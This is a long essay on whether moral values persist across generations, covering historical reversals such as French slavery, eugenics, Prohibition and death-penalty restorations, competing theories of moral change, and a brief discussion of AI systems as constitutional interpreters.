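In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), Madison replied that the dead also leave improvements, and that people who accept the benefits owe something in return. Resisting a conquest benefits many later generations, and 19 years may not be enough to repay the debt that funded it. He feared that a government facing regular renewal would lose the respect that comes with age and encourage factions, and that it might one day lapse with nothing to replace it. If property laws expired too, owners would fight over every renewal, and few people would invest as the expiry date approached.

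Madison's deepest argument is that majority rule, which Jefferson relies on, itself depends on tacit consent. Madison thought people tacitly accept established laws when they don't object. Without tacit consent, a majority couldn't bind newcomers who never agreed to majority rule, and a society would need everyone's agreement again whenever a child came of age.

This is a good reply to the claim that laws expire automatically, but silence is weak evidence of consent when objecting achieves nothing. Even if most Americans disliked a clause of the Constitution, they could not remove it without the approval of 38 states. The debt to earlier generations also doesn't require anyone to share their values. Someone can repay the debt from her grandfather's war and still think he was wrong about women. The Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living* notes that people often quote Jefferson's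 letter in support of a living constitution. But Jefferson wanted the living to write their own laws instead of having judges reinterpret old ones.

Some American states use a milder version of his idea. New York asks its voters every 20 years whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution, and they voted no in 1977, 1997 and 2017. Those votes are better evidence of consent than silence is, though some voters may have said no only because they feared what a convention would do.

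### Consulting the original interpreters

AI might let later generations consult a text's first interpreters. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines a dominant world power that trains an AI to understand and enforce a constitution. A stored copy of the original AI would check later versions, as in Finnveden and colleagues' scheme for institutions. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court.

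Such an interpreter would be very useful where the meaning of a word or phrase had changed. It could report how people used "unusual" or "bear arms" when its developers trained it, so nobody would need to count phrases in old newspapers.

But the ghosts would not always agree. In 1791 Madison told Congress that it had no power to create a national bank, while Hamilton persuaded President Washington that it did. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed a bill for a second bank because he thought long practice and public acceptance had settled the question. Anyone who consulted his ghost would have to choose between his view in 1791 and his view in 1816. A single AI would give a single answer, but only because its developers had chosen one reading when they trained it, perhaps without noticing the other.

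The answer would also depend on the question. Suppose a court in 1954 had been able to consult an interpreter from 1868. If the judges asked whether the amendment's drafters expected it to close segregated schools, the system's answer would probably be no. If they asked whether a state may use its schools to mark one race as inferior, the answer might also be no, which would close the schools. Balkin and Solum could then continue their disagreement by arguing over which question to ask.

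People might also refuse to obey. In a story in the Talmud, Rabbi Eliezer argues with his colleagues over whether an oven is ritually clean, and a voice from heaven declares that he is right. Rabbi Joshua replies that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stands. A court could disregard a stored interpreter's ruling in the same way, unless the interpreter controlled the police. In MacAskill's scenario, the interpreter does control the police, or the police are machines loyal to the constitution.

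An incorruptible enforcer would prevent most drift in how people apply the text, but it would also prevent them from softening bad laws, as they have done through such drift. MacAskill thinks that a modified form of the American founders' liberal values might persist for an extremely long time in this way. In 1788, however, their constitution required states to return escaped slaves to their owners. An incorruptible enforcer would have carried out that clause until someone amended it. In 1860, 15 of the 33 states allowed slavery, so its opponents had no hope of winning the three quarters of states needed for an amendment.

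## Which moral changes did later generations reverse?

The United States abolished slavery in 1865 and has never restored it. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it eight years later and abolished it for good only in 1848. A moral reversal occurs when a society gives up a moral position that it had once adopted as new. Reversals take several forms, which can overlap:

- The society returns to its earlier position, as France did in 1802.
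- It moves to a third position. A country that has banned alcohol may later allow it, but only from licensed sellers.
- The law changes back although opinion hasn't. A dictator can ban abortion without persuading anyone that it is wrong.
- People come to condemn something that reformers had seen as progress.

A change in the law alone isn't value drift.

### Five reversals

In 1789 Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, grew about 40 per cent of the world's sugar with the labour of nearly half a million slaves. They revolted in 1791. French commissioners freed them in 1793, partly because they needed soldiers against Britain and Spain, and on 4 February 1794 France's National Convention extended abolition to every French colony. The Convention received 653 messages of congratulation. However, abolition took effect only in Saint-Domingue, Guadeloupe and Guiana. Planters elsewhere refused to comply or,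 as in Martinique, accepted British rule to keep their slaves.

Britain returned Martinique to France in 1802. Napoleon, several of whose advisers defended the planters, kept slavery there and restored it in Guadeloupe and Guiana. Several thousand people died in the fighting in Guadeloupe. His army failed in Saint-Domingue, which became independent in 1804. Force and the planters' profits brought about this reversal, and there is little sign that the French public had changed its mind. Argument mattered more in 1848, when a revolution gave power to long-standing abolitionists, who freed about 250,000 people and compensated the owners.

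Compulsory sterilisation began as a reform. Indiana passed the first law in 1907, more than 30 American states eventually had one, and doctors sterilised over 60,000 people under them. Sweden's Social Democrats backed a similar law in 1934, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell write in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that many supporters thought heredity caused crime and poverty, people with bad heredity had the most children, and civilisation would collapse unless this stopped. These supporters compared the danger to a plague, during which a state may override individual rights.

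Some of the evidence against them came early. Suppose a condition appears only in people with two copies of a gene. If q is the gene's share of all copies in the population, q² of the people have the condition. If none of them has children, the gene's share after n generations is:

q/(1 + nq)

If a recessive condition affects one person in 100, sterilising everyone who has it would still leave about one person in 1,000 affected after 22 generations. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917, before most of the sterilisations took place. The Nazi programme later discredited the policy, yet North Carolina carried out most of its sterilisations after 1945. Arguments about consent and equal rights helped to end the practice by the 1970s, and Sweden and North Carolina later compensated victims. Values probably changed as well as factual beliefs, because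 most people would now object to forced sterilisation even if the condition were certain to pass to the children.

Prohibition lasted less than 14 years. The Eighteenth Amendment, which 46 of the 48 states ratified, banned making and selling alcoholic drinks in the United States from January 1920. Many supporters thought the ban would protect wives and children from drunken husbands. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that drinking fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then climbed back to 60 or 70 per cent within several years. Gangs supplied much of the alcohol, and once the Depression began, the government badly needed the tax that legal sales would bring.

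Cost and new evidence did the most to end Prohibition. In 1932 John D. Rockefeller Jr., a teetotaller who had helped fund the campaign for the ban, endorsed repeal because he thought Prohibition had increased drinking and contempt for the law. He still hated drinking but no longer thought a ban was the right way to reduce it. After repeal in December 1933, most states allowed alcohol but controlled its sale by licensing sellers or running the shops themselves, though Mississippi kept its own ban until 1966.

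Courts in much of Europe once tortured suspects because their rules of proof for serious crimes required two eyewitnesses or a confession. Prussia abolished judicial torture in 1754 and Austria in 1776, and most other European governments had followed by the middle of the nineteenth century. People who believed in progress expected torture to disappear altogether. They believed, as Rejali sums it up in *How Not to Talk About Torture*, that barbaric practices die out as societies become civilized.

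Torture declined in the nineteenth century and became much more common in the twentieth, according to Einolf's *The Fall and Rise of Torture* (2007). Stalin authorised his police to beat prisoners, and French forces tortured an estimated 300,000 people during the Algerian war of 1954 to 1962. Einolf argues that no theory of the earlier decline can explain the return. He finds that in both periods torturers mostly chose people who were not full members of society, such as slaves, foreigners, prisoners of war and religious or ethnic outsiders.

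The return of torture is less of a reversal than it seems, since many people may never have objected to torturing outsiders. Its purpose had also changed, as twentieth-century states mostly tortured people to get information or spread fear, not to satisfy legal rules of proof. War and threats to the state's power revived the practice, but governments usually denied it instead of arguing that it was right, and most of these countries kept their legal bans.

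Soviet Russia legalised abortion on request in November 1920, before any other modern state. The officials responsible called abortion an evil, but wanted women to go to hospitals instead of untrained abortionists. In June 1936 Stalin's government, which wanted more births, banned it except on a few medical grounds. Many women had objected to a draft of the ban published for discussion, often because they had no room for another child. Births rose briefly, then fell again as illegal abortions spread. The government lifted the ban in November 1955, two years after Stalin's death, citing the harm that illegal abortions did to women.

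The Soviet state banned abortion in 1936, and evidence of the harm this caused later helped to end the ban. Neither the ban nor its repeal required a shift in public opinion. The officials who legalized abortion in 1920 and those who banned it in 1936 agreed that it was bad, but disagreed about whether women's safety or the birth rate mattered more.

### How often countries restore the death penalty

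The death penalty is a better case for counting, because each country either has it in law or doesn't. Amnesty International's *Abolitionist and Retentionist Countries as of December 2022* (2023) lists by year the 103 countries and territories that abolished the penalty since 1976, either for all crimes or for ordinary ones such as murder.

Two of the 103 countries that had abolished the death penalty (about 2 per cent) later restored it. Liberia did so in 2008. Burkina Faso's parliament voted on 20 October 2026 to restore it for crimes including terrorism, treason, and importing expired or banned products that kill someone, Reuters reports in *Burkina Faso parliament votes to restore death penalty* (2026).

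This figure is too low, because the list leaves out some abolitions that were later reversed. The Philippines first abolished the death penalty in 1987, but the list includes only its second abolition, in 2006. Gambia abolished the death penalty in 1993 and restored it two years later, so the country isn't on the list. Adding these two abolitions and Zimbabwe's in 2024 brings the total to 106, of which governments have reversed four, or 3.8 per cent.

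| Country | Abolished | Restored | Abolished again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 1987 | 1993 | 2006 |
| Gambia | 1993 | 1995 | No |
| Liberia | 2005 | 2008 | No |
| Burkina Faso | 2018 | 2026 | No |
| *Abolished before 1976:* | | | |
| Nepal | 1946 | 1985 | 1990 |
| Papua New Guinea | 1970s | 1991 | 2022 |

The 106 abolitions have lasted about 3,000 country-years in total. Four reversals in that time is a risk of about 0.13 per cent a year, well below the 0.5 per cent that Trammell guessed for institutions losing their purpose. At a constant 0.13 per cent, about one abolition in eight would be reversed within a century. But the risk seems to be highest at the start, since all four reversals came within eight years of abolition. Older abolitions can be reversed too, as happened in Nepal and Papua New Guinea, which the calculation excludes because they first abolished the death penalty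 before 1976.

These votes differ in how much they show about public opinion. Amnesty International reported that Papua New Guinea's elected parliament voted 48 to 19 to restore the death penalty for murder, rape and other extreme violence. Burkina Faso's vote was unanimous, but La Nación's *Burkina Faso's parliament unanimously votes to reinstate the death penalty* notes that the military junta had dissolved all political parties. It also dates the country's last known execution to 1988, so the 2018 law had abolished a penalty that was already out of use.

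Israel abolished the death penalty for ordinary crimes in 1954 but recently legalised hanging for terrorism, as Common Dreams reports in *'Landmark Victory' for Human Rights as Lebanon Becomes First Arab Nation*. It is hard to say whether this is a reversal, because the answer depends on whether terrorism counts as an ordinary crime.

Abolition of the death penalty remains widespread but has slowed. Amnesty International's *Death penalty in 2025* (2026) counts 113 countries that had abolished it for all crimes by the end of 2025. Motazedi (2026), in *Amnesty International Global Report (2025)*, adds that no country joined them that year, and that Chad and Peru set up commissions to consider bringing the penalty back. Kyrgyzstan's president tried to restore it, but the constitutional court stopped him. Lebanon's parliament has since voted for abolition, which would make Lebanon the 114th country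 once the president signs, according to Outlook India's *Lebanon Abolishes Death Penalty*.

A count of countries also gives Nauru the same weight as China. Motazedi reports that recorded executions rose by 78 per cent in 2025, to the highest number since 1981, although no country that had abolished the death penalty restored it that year.

### When moral gains are lost

Most of the governments that restored the death penalty were responding to violent crime or attacks on the state, or claimed to be. Buchanan and Powell's theory predicts that threats can also reverse a different kind of moral change, the growth of concern for people outside one's own group. They call this inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only in favourable conditions. They list physical danger, infectious disease, fierce competition between groups and a lack of institutions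 for peaceful cooperation among the conditions that threaten it.

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Early humans often lived in such conditions, where strangers could bring violence or disease.
2. People therefore evolved a readiness to shut strangers out when they detect these threats, and to be more open when they don't.
3. The readiness responds to what people believe, whether or not the threat is real.
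4. So inclusive gains tend to erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people come to think they have.
5. Leaders who would benefit can bring this about, either by starting real conflicts or by spreading false fears.

The second premise depends on one mistake doing more damage than the other. Suppose one stranger in 20 is dangerous, and a person loses 100 points by trusting a dangerous stranger and 2 by shunning a harmless one. Someone who trusts everyone then loses 5 points per stranger on average, and someone who shuns everyone loses 1.9. Evolution could therefore favour suspicion of strangers even if it is wrong 19 times out of 20. Buchanan and Powell add that people readily blame a whole group for one member's violence but don't give the group similar credit for one member's kindness.

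If one group arms itself against an imagined attack, its neighbours may arm in response, giving both sides a real reason to be afraid. Leaders can also use schools to restrict whom moral rules cover. A Nazi manual told teachers to teach pupils the Golden Rule, but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades".

Buchanan and Powell's theory fits eugenics and torture well, because eugenicists described some of their fellow citizens as carriers of disease and torturers have mostly chosen outsiders. It fits French slavery less well, because Napoleon's government restored slavery without first having to frighten the French public. Prohibition and Soviet abortion law had little to do with outsiders, but Buchanan and Powell don't claim to explain every kind of moral loss.

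A harder problem is that perceived threat is easy to find after the event, because somebody will have warned of danger before almost any loss of tolerance. Threat alone is not enough to cause a reversal, since Norway did not restore the death penalty after a terrorist murdered 77 people in 2011, nor did France after the Paris attacks of 2015. Buchanan and Powell answer doubts about testing by saying that a theory can be useful even if no single observation would refute it. That is fair for a general framework, but a convincing test would measure people's fears before a reversal and show that they predict which societies reverse earlier moral changes.

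Other critics think Buchanan and Powell concede too much to conservatives who say that human nature limits how far moral concern can spread. If inclusive morality survives only in safe and prosperous societies, it may fail where people most need it. Buchanan and Powell can answer that governments can change these conditions by reducing disease, improving security and building institutions that let groups cooperate. But this answer offers little help to a society already at war. Another critic agrees that human morality is flexible but gives a different account of how it evolved. If that account is right, threat may not be the main reason people's moral concern shrinks.

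### Why reversals are under-counted

People usually call a change progress only after it has lasted. In 1919 many Americans considered Prohibition a great moral advance, and some compared it to the abolition of slavery. Hardly anyone now considers its repeal a moral loss, because the people who rejected Prohibition taught their children that it had been a mistake. Few people now regard the decline of the old Christian teaching on usury as a moral loss either.

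When a reform is reversed and later restored, records often show only the later success. Amnesty's table dates Italy's abolition of the death penalty for ordinary crimes to 1947, but Italy had first abolished it in 1889, and Mussolini's government began to restore it in 1926. Similarly, a history of French slavery that started with the decree of 1848 would omit the first abolition in 1794 and its reversal in 1802.

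Suppose a society adopts 100 reforms. It keeps 80 throughout, abandons ten for good, and abandons another ten but later readopts them. A historian who lists the reforms accepted today, with the date each was last adopted, will find 90 successes and no reversals, even though the society reversed 20 per cent of its reforms.

Recent reforms have also had less time to be reversed. About half of the 103 places on Amnesty's list first appear there in 1996 or later, and until October 2026 Burkina Faso's abolition would have counted as a reform that had lasted.

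Counting laws can also lead to the opposite mistake of seeing a reversal of values where there was none. Rockefeller changed sides on Prohibition without changing what he wanted, and Stalin could ban abortion without anyone else's agreement. A good count would therefore start from what reformers called progress at the time, including reforms that people now find foolish or cruel, and record changes of opinion separately from changes in the law.

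## What does the record of moral change let us expect?

Suppose support for legal divorce in some country rose from 30 to 60 per cent over 40 years. A forecaster who knew only this could explain it in several ways:

- A steady force, such as better arguments, pushed opinion upwards. Support should keep rising.
- The country grew richer and safer. Support should last as long as those conditions do.
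- One election or one gifted campaigner happened to tip the balance. Support could easily have fallen instead, so its rise is a poor guide to its future.

The trend alone can't show which explanation is right, so researchers have compared many countries and issues, and historians have asked how easily particular changes could have failed.

### Are countries becoming more alike?

Inglehart, who had studied Europeans raised in post-war prosperity, later worked with the German political scientist Christian Welzel on a theory meant to apply worldwide. They relied mainly on the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has since covered 105 countries. Welzel uses 12 of its questions to measure "emancipative" values, which include equality between the sexes, tolerance of divorce and homosexuality, and raising children to be independent.

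According to Welzel's *Freedom Rising* (2014), resources such as money and education make freedom useful to people, who come to value it and then gain legal rights to it. Freedom may thus begin as an instrumental value and become a terminal one. idw, a German science news service, quotes Welzel as saying that people's descendants become more secular and self-confident in their morals as a population grows richer, better educated and longer-lived. On this theory, lasting poverty could reverse the change.

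In 2000 Inglehart and Wayne Baker compared 65 societies and found that economic development was associated with shifts in values. But historically Protestant, Orthodox and Confucian societies still held different values at similar levels of wealth.

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested whether countries' values are growing more alike. They used 40 questions asked in every round of the World Values Survey up to 2022, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. They scaled the answers from 0 to 1, averaged them within each country, and measured how widely the national averages were spread. The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions, including by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience.

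| Question | Countries | Earlier answers | Later answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is obedience important in a child? | Australia, Pakistan | 39%, 32% | 18%, 49% | 7 points, then 31 |
| Is divorce justifiable? (0 to 1) | Australia, Pakistan | 0.45, 0.10 | 0.74, 0.15 | 0.35, then 0.59 |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (0 to 1) | Canada, Hong Kong | 0.49, 0.29 | 0.74, 0.44 | 0.20, then 0.30 |

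Canada and Hong Kong both roughly doubled their income per person between 2000 and 2020, so wealth alone doesn't explain why their values diverged. In Europe, richer countries had more distinctive values, but Jackson and Medvedev found no significant link in Asia or Africa, where they had fewer countries to compare. Neighbouring countries' values also became more alike. The link between geographic closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh.

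Across 33 countries surveyed in each of three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Projecting the early trend would therefore have overestimated later divergence. Earlier theorists had also been wrong, because they expected more convergence than occurred.

### Arguments that appeal to almost everyone

A Swedish team led by Pontus Strimling has made the most detailed case for a steady force behind moral change. According to their moral argument theory, arguments about harm, fairness and liberty matter to nearly everybody, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity matter only to moral conservatives. To test this, the team asks people which arguments could support each side of an issue. The side with better support from arguments about harm, fairness and liberty has the "argument advantage" and should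 become more popular over time.

Let l and c be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the favoured opinion, and p its share in the whole population. The advantage, a, runs from 0 to 1, and k combines how often people hear arguments with how easily they change their minds. At each step:

change in l = k[(1 − l)p − (1 − a)l(1 − p)]

change in c = k(p − c)

Liberals are easier to talk into the favoured opinion than out of it. Conservatives are equally open to both sides, so they move towards whatever the population as a whole thinks. Suppose that half the population is liberal, both groups are evenly split, a is 0.5 and k is 0.1. In the first step, support rises from 50 to 51.25 per cent among liberals and doesn't change among conservatives. In the second, support among conservatives rises to 50.06 per cent.

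In 2019 the team reported that the theory fitted 44 years of American polls. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling explains why support for gay rights grew so fast. The case for same-sex marriage rests on fairness, while the case against it rests on authority and purity. Both sides have powerful arguments about euthanasia, so opinion on it changes more slowly.

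Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies. They asked 965 people in the United States and Greece to rate the arguments, and the two countries' ratings agreed almost perfectly. The correlation between argument advantage and the worldwide change in opinion was 0.63, so the advantage accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in opinion change between issues. Opinion also moved faster in societies where people relied more on arguments about harm and fairness.

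The theory failed on immigrants' rights, which lost support even though arguments about fairness favour them. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising migration changed what people worried about. Their figures also show that, contrary to the theory, acceptance of parents beating their children rose on average in the 35 countries with data, although the arguments about harm, fairness and liberty are mostly against it.

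Countries can move in the same direction and still grow apart, so these findings need not conflict with Jackson and Medvedev's. Worldwide, the odds that someone accepts homosexuality (those who do, divided by those who don't) grew by a factor of about 1.9 per decade. If the odds grow at this rate in two countries where acceptance starts at 20 per cent and 5 per cent, the gap widens from 15 points to 37 after 30 years, then shrinks to 21 after 60. We would therefore see a widening gap that levels off if countries were at different stages of the same change, but also if they had diverged permanently. Pakistan's growing attachment to obedience fits permanent divergence better.

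### Can the theory predict?

People rated the arguments after much of the change had already happened. A side's victory may make it easier to think of fairness arguments for that side. A forecast made before the change avoids this problem.

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) published their forecasts in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* before the General Social Survey released its next results. That survey, delayed until 2021 by the pandemic, covered 60 of their issues. They correctly predicted the direction of change for 68 per cent of these, compared with 60 per cent for a method that extended past trends. But their typical error was 5.4 percentage points, only slightly below the 5.7 points they would have got by predicting no change.

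The test was unusually hard. The survey had moved from interviews to the internet, and its response rate had fallen from 60 to 17 per cent. When the team left out 14 issues connected with the George Floyd protests and the attack on the Capitol, their success rate rose to 76 per cent, though they had not planned this exclusion in advance. They expect steady pressure from arguments to matter more over decades, as the effects of single events fade, but three years is too short a period to test this.

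An experiment supports the theory's main assumption. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) gave 375 Americans short arguments on nine issues. Arguments about care and fairness persuaded both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority and tradition persuaded only conservatives, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*. Earlier experiments of this kind had mixed results.

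Strimling told Nautilus, a science magazine, that good arguments move opinion only when people are discussing the question. A government could stop this process by banning the discussion.

### Values and energy

The historian Ian Morris offers a rival explanation in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He argues that how a society gets its energy determines how it has to organize itself, and that its values adapt to that organization. Foragers share food and move often, so they dislike rulers and large differences in wealth, but tolerate a lot of violence. Farming societies need people to do hard, repetitive work under direction, and mostly accept kings, forced labour and the authority of men over women. Societies that burn coal and oil do best with educated, mobile workers of both sexes. They reject political inequality and violence, and tolerate unequal wealth within limits.

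Morris's explanation relies partly on competition between societies, in which those with ill-fitting values lose out. But people may also adjust their values when new kinds of work make the old ones inconvenient. Either way, arguments matter much less than Strimling's team believe. Morris thinks people in each age tend to be persuaded by ideas that suit it.

Morris's theory explains broad contrasts better than particular cases. Classical Athens lived by farming and trade, but its male citizens, who kept slaves, governed themselves as political equals. Qatar uses more energy per person than almost any other country but remains a monarchy in which men have considerable legal authority over women. Morris could reply that Qatar sells its fuel instead of building an industrial economy around it. That is plausible, but it explains values by the work people do rather than the energy they use. Canada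 and Hong Kong are harder for him to explain, since both have modern economies and their values still moved apart.

If Morris is right, we can't assume that modern values will last when modern conditions change. A society whose economy no longer needed human workers might place little value on equality.

### Could slavery have survived?

Danaher's observation that abolition followed industrialization suggests that machines made abolition likely. Some historians disagree. Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that many Britons had long thought slavery wrong but did nothing about it until the American Revolution. Each side then accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and opposing the slave trade became a way to show that Britain deserved its power. A small network of Quakers and evangelical Christians took the opportunity. If the colonies had stayed in the empire,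 American and Caribbean planters could have resisted abolition together.

MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that a modern world with widespread legal slavery was a real possibility. The best evidence is that economic interest did not require abolition. The historian Seymour Drescher showed in 1977 that Britain's slave colonies were thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that suppressing the Atlantic trade cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year for 60 years. The Netherlands was also rich, commercial and largely Protestant, but it had only a weak abolition movement and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863. Forced labour also remained useful in industrial economies. Manchester's steam-powered mills bought cotton that American slaves had picked, and Nazi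 Germany put millions of forced labourers to work.

One reason to think abolition was likely is that many people turned against slavery at about the same time. French and Scottish philosophers had already attacked slavery when Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777. Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780, and Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade. That year, about 390,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the trade, far more than a few leaders could have persuaded without a receptive public. The historian Thomas Haskell argued that people had learned from long-distance trade to think about the remote effects of their actions, including the effects on the slaves who grew their sugar. The enslaved also fought for their freedom, in Saint-Domingue in 1791 and in Jamaica in 1831, two years before Parliament voted for emancipation in the British colonies.

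But these movements were not independent. Quakers in Pennsylvania and England wrote to one another, and Denmark expected Britain to act soon. Forethought notes that many countries later gave up slavery under British pressure. The evidence makes it likely that somebody would have organized against slavery by about 1850. It is much weaker evidence that they would have won almost everywhere, because that depended on the support of the world's most powerful navy.

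### The expanding circle

The philosopher Peter Singer saw a direction in moral history that did not depend on such accidents. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he argued that people evolved to care about relatives and about those who return favours, and that reasoning then carried their concern further:

1. Someone who defends her conduct to her group has to give reasons that others can accept. "Because it benefits me" won't do.
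2. She must therefore count her own interests as no more important than those of others in the group.
3. The same reasoning applies to the group, which is only one among many.
4. Nothing justifies stopping before the circle includes every being that can suffer.

This would help explain why arguments about harm and fairness persuade so widely. But people can see where an argument leads and refuse to follow it, particularly when they would have to give something up. According to Forethought, factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 they were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year.

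Gwern objects in *The Narrowing Circle* that the story of an expanding moral circle counts only the beings that people let in. Gods, spirits and ancestors once had strong claims on almost everyone, and in much of the world they now have none. He gives graves, family estates, fetuses and prisoners as further examples. He says people who believe in the expanding circle overlook these losses because they define what was excluded as unreal or unimportant.

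Singer's defenders can answer that a person who stops sacrificing to Apollo has changed a factual belief, and that her concern hasn't narrowed because Apollo never existed. This is a good answer for gods but a weaker one for the dead, who certainly existed, and for fetuses and prisoners, who exist now. Someone may always have believed that death is the end and still think it wrong to break a promise to her dead grandfather. If her children share that belief but see nothing wrong in breaking the promise, their values differ from hers. The circle of moral concern has certainly widened for slaves, women and foreigners, but it hasn't widened steadily for every group.

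### How many independent histories are there?

The surveys contain hundreds of thousands of answers, but more answers only make each country's average more precise. They don't provide more countries, and countries copy one another. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton raised this problem in 1889, when a colleague counted similar customs in different societies as separate evidence. If the changes in N countries have an average correlation of r with one another, they carry about as much information as this number of independent countries:

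N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

If the correlation between any two countries were 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, 76 countries would amount to about three independent cases. Adding more countries could never raise that number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

Jackson and Medvedev adjusted for the similarity of neighbouring countries and still found divergence. This makes it more certain that values diverged between 1981 and 2022, but not that they would diverge again under other circumstances. They say their result may be specific to the decades after decolonization and the Cold War. Strimling and colleagues repeatedly divided their societies into two random halves and found similar changes in both, but both halves had access to the same films, churches and international campaigns.

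Morris's evidence is better for farming than for fossil fuels. People began farming independently in the Middle East, China, Mexico and elsewhere, and large farming states in all these places had kings and nobles. Industrialization began once, in Britain, and spread from there, so nobody can compare it with an industrial revolution that began in a Confucian or Islamic society.

### From past agreement to future agreement

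Moorhouse and MacAskill use this point in their essay for Forethought, which also argues that people today agree mostly about things that are useful for almost any purpose. They offer several explanations for the spread of liberal values. These values may have spread in a single wave, and others could easily have spread instead, for example if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal societies may do better economically under present technology. Or conforming may help countries trade and avoid war. None of these explanations gives a reason to expect agreement to keep growing once conditions change.

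Pressure to conform can change real beliefs as well as public statements. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Modern people are bound to see a trend towards modern values as an improvement, since they hold those values. Someone with other values would judge the trend differently. For example, a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might regret that American women stopped having four children each, because the United States could otherwise have more than a billion people today.

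Moorhouse and MacAskill add that slaves, women and workers won better treatment partly by protesting. Chickens and people who don't yet exist can't protest, so even a mechanism that worked reliably in the past might not help them.

Strimling's results suggest a reply, because argument advantage explains why opinion moved faster on homosexuality than on euthanasia. Wealth or conformity might explain why opinion became more liberal in general, but they don't obviously explain that difference. Arguments could also remain persuasive if the economy changed. But this reply works only where arguments about harm and fairness mostly favour one side. Both sides of the debate over whether it is good to create more happy people can appeal to harm and fairness, so the theory predicts slow change at best.

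Another reply is that people with different values may not need to agree. In a summary of the essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill imagines environmentalists who want to preserve Earth's ecosystems and utilitarians who want to spread joy as widely as possible. The environmentalists could keep Earth while the utilitarians settled distant galaxies. He thinks such bargains are the most likely route to a very good future, but warns that they could fail if both groups wanted the same resources, or if one threatened to create what the other most hated.

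## How can moral progress be told from corruption?

Even if values changed entirely at random, history would seem to lead towards the values people hold today. Imagine that support for some practice moves up or down at random each year, and let s² be the variance of a year's step (its average squared size). Squaring the total change gives the square of every step plus the products of different steps, and the products average zero because the steps are independent. The expected squared distance between support today and support t years ago is therefore:

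t × s²

If support for a value drifts at random, typically by 1 percentage point a year, its typical distance from today's level is 20 points for 400 years ago, 10 points for 100 years ago and 5 points for 25 years ago. Random drift can therefore look like steady progress to anyone who assumes today's values are right. Someone looking back in 1626 would have seen the same approach to the values of 1626, and a century from now support will typically be 10 points away from where it is today.

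A single value that drifts at random may move back and forth across its present level, so its history may not look like steady progress towards the present. But for n independent values, the total squared distance from their present levels typically differs from its average by √(2/n) of that average, which is 20 per cent for 50 values. Most random histories of 50 values would therefore look like fairly steady progress towards the present.

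Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whither Moral Progress?*, makes the same point without the arithmetic. He jokes about someone who plots the shrinking difference between past and present, extends the line, and concludes that the future will be even less different from the present than the present is. People can imagine descendants morally wiser than themselves. Yudkowsky, for example, is unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees but can easily picture a later civilization that counts them as people. He admits this doesn't prove that past changes were improvements. *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* reports a similar objection from readers, who expected later generations to condemn them, but only because values change at random.

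Over a long enough period, a real trend would move support further than chance does. If support also rises by a steady m points a year, the expected squared distance becomes t·s² + t²·m². With m at 0.1, the trend moves support by 10 points in 100 years, about as much as chance typically does, and by 40 points in 400 years, twice as much as chance. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested counting how often societies reversed their moral judgements, since a random walk should produce more reversals than a trend would. By that measure, the abolition of the death penalty doesn't look like a random walk, because governments have seldom restored the penalty after abolishing it, though many abolitions are recent.

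But a society could also grow steadily crueller, so a trend is not enough. People need a standard of improvement.

### Three test cases

*PhD on moral progress bibliography review* remarks that defining moral progress as a change for the morally better is correct but uninformative. More specific definitions are informative but incorrect. If progress meant only that people helped one another more, a world in which they did nothing else would be perfect by definition. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who compared such a life to ants following each other in a circle. We can still sensibly ask whether that world would be good, so "progress" must mean something more.

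Three cases help to compare the standards that people have proposed:

- The abolition of slavery.
- A pill. A servant longs to leave her master, who secretly puts a pill in her food. From then on she values serving him for its own sake and is content.
- The decline of honour. In 1804 the American vice president, Aaron Burr, killed Alexander Hamilton in a duel over some disparaging remarks. Many gentlemen then thought an insult obliged them to fight, and hardly any of their successors do.

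### Whose values?

The simplest standard for judging a change in values is the values people hold today. Nobody can judge from values they don't hold, and people can still use their present values to criticise present behaviour, as when someone who cares about suffering condemns the farms that feed her. But any society could pass this test, because it would be judging itself by its own values, however much they had changed. Forethought imagines people designing digital minds that never complain and genuinely enjoy a kind of servitude that might still be bad. If those minds later judged the change by their own values, they would call it progress.

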